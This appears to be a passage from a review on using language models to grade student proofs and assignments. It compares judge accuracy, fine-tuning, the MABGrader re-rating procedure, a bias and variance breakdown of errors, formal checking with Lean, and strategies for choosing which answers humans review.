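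Some recent judges match humans closely without special remedies. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers to factual questions, which it sorted into three categories. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. But in the tutoring study, a newer Gemini model set to maximum reasoning did no better than its predecessor at the default setting. A stronger model seems to help more when the judge lacks knowledge or skill than when the standard is unclear.

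A model's accuracy on one set of answers may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* states in its full title that this agreement "is specific to model, prompt and institution".

### Training the judge or making it defend every grade

Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, continuing their training on graded examples. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these examples by inserting errors into correct proofs to match a target score. With a reference answer and a marking scheme, the larger model's QWK rose from 0.36 to 0.47. Without them, it rose only from −0.11 to 0.06, so training did not replace the added context.

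An alternative to training is MABGrader, the same researchers' procedure for making a judge defend every grade. The next grade it examines is the one with the highest value of

$$\text{average rating} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of the current round, $n$ is the number of times the judge has rated the grade's justification, and the researchers set $c$ to 0.25. The ratings run from 0 to 1. The second term keeps one poor rating from immediately ruling out a grade. The judge rates each of the eight grades once before the formula applies, so only eight of the 16 rounds remain for rating the most promising grades again.

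Both methods can make scores more accurate by removing an average bias, by reducing the remaining errors, or by doing both. The published figures allow a rough separation, because

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

The "before" figures are for the untrained model in the first two rows and for a majority vote of 16 runs in the others:

| Judge and remedy | Squared error, before | After | Part due to bias, before | After |
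|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning | 16.0 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuning | 8.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MABGrader | 6.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, MABGrader | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, MABGrader | 9.3 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MABGrader | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

About three-quarters of Gemini's improvement came from removing its leniency. Kimi's total error fell only because its bias disappeared, while its other errors grew from 4.7 to 7.0. Subtracting a fixed number of points from Kimi's scores might have helped more, with much less computation. The larger Qwen model's bias and other errors both fell with either remedy, so it may have become better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

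The fine-tuning result needs to be tested on other problems because the model may have learned details of the benchmark's six problems or their marking schemes. Its training examples came from four competitions, including the one that supplied those six problems. MABGrader requires no training, but it relies on a reference answer and a marking scheme, which limits it to problems that somebody has already solved.

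### Checking with a program

A program can settle some questions that a language model answers unreliably. In the circuit-analysis study, GPT-4o treated equivalent expressions as different, but an algebra system would recognize that they are equivalent. A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm that every step of a formal proof is valid. But someone must first translate the student's proof into Lean's language, and a translator who fills in a missing step would make an incomplete proof look complete.

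An exact check also can't determine how many points an error should lose. In the trigonometry example, a program could prove that the student's substitution is wrong by testing it at x = π/4, where 2 sin x cos x is 1 and 2 sin 2x is 2. But Gemini had already identified the error, and the check would not help determine whether the student deserved 2 points or 11.

### Deciding what people should review

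People can settle such questions, but using a model saves them little time if they have to regrade every answer. They could review only the answers on which several models disagree. The tutoring study shows that this method misses errors the models share, because the models agree on the wrong verdict and nobody reviews the answer.

Regrading a random sample can expose shared errors. If a teacher had regraded 50 randomly chosen student exams, they would have found about 14 of Gemini's large errors, enough to show that it had a problem and probably whether it was too generous. Scoring the answers before seeing the judge's scores keeps the teacher from being influenced by them. Cohn and colleagues took the same precaution with their 29 disputes, and settling them took about 90 minutes.

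Mahinpei and colleagues recommend that models point out possible problems and leave the grade to a teaching assistant. They also had 13 other teaching assistants rank anonymous comments on the students' work. When comments from both human graders were available, the assistants ranked o3-mini's first in 28 of 81 cases, the graduate assistant's in 25 and the undergraduate's in 15. In the other 13 cases, they preferred to write their own. They valued the model's detailed explanations of serious errors, but found its comments on mostly correct proofs too long.
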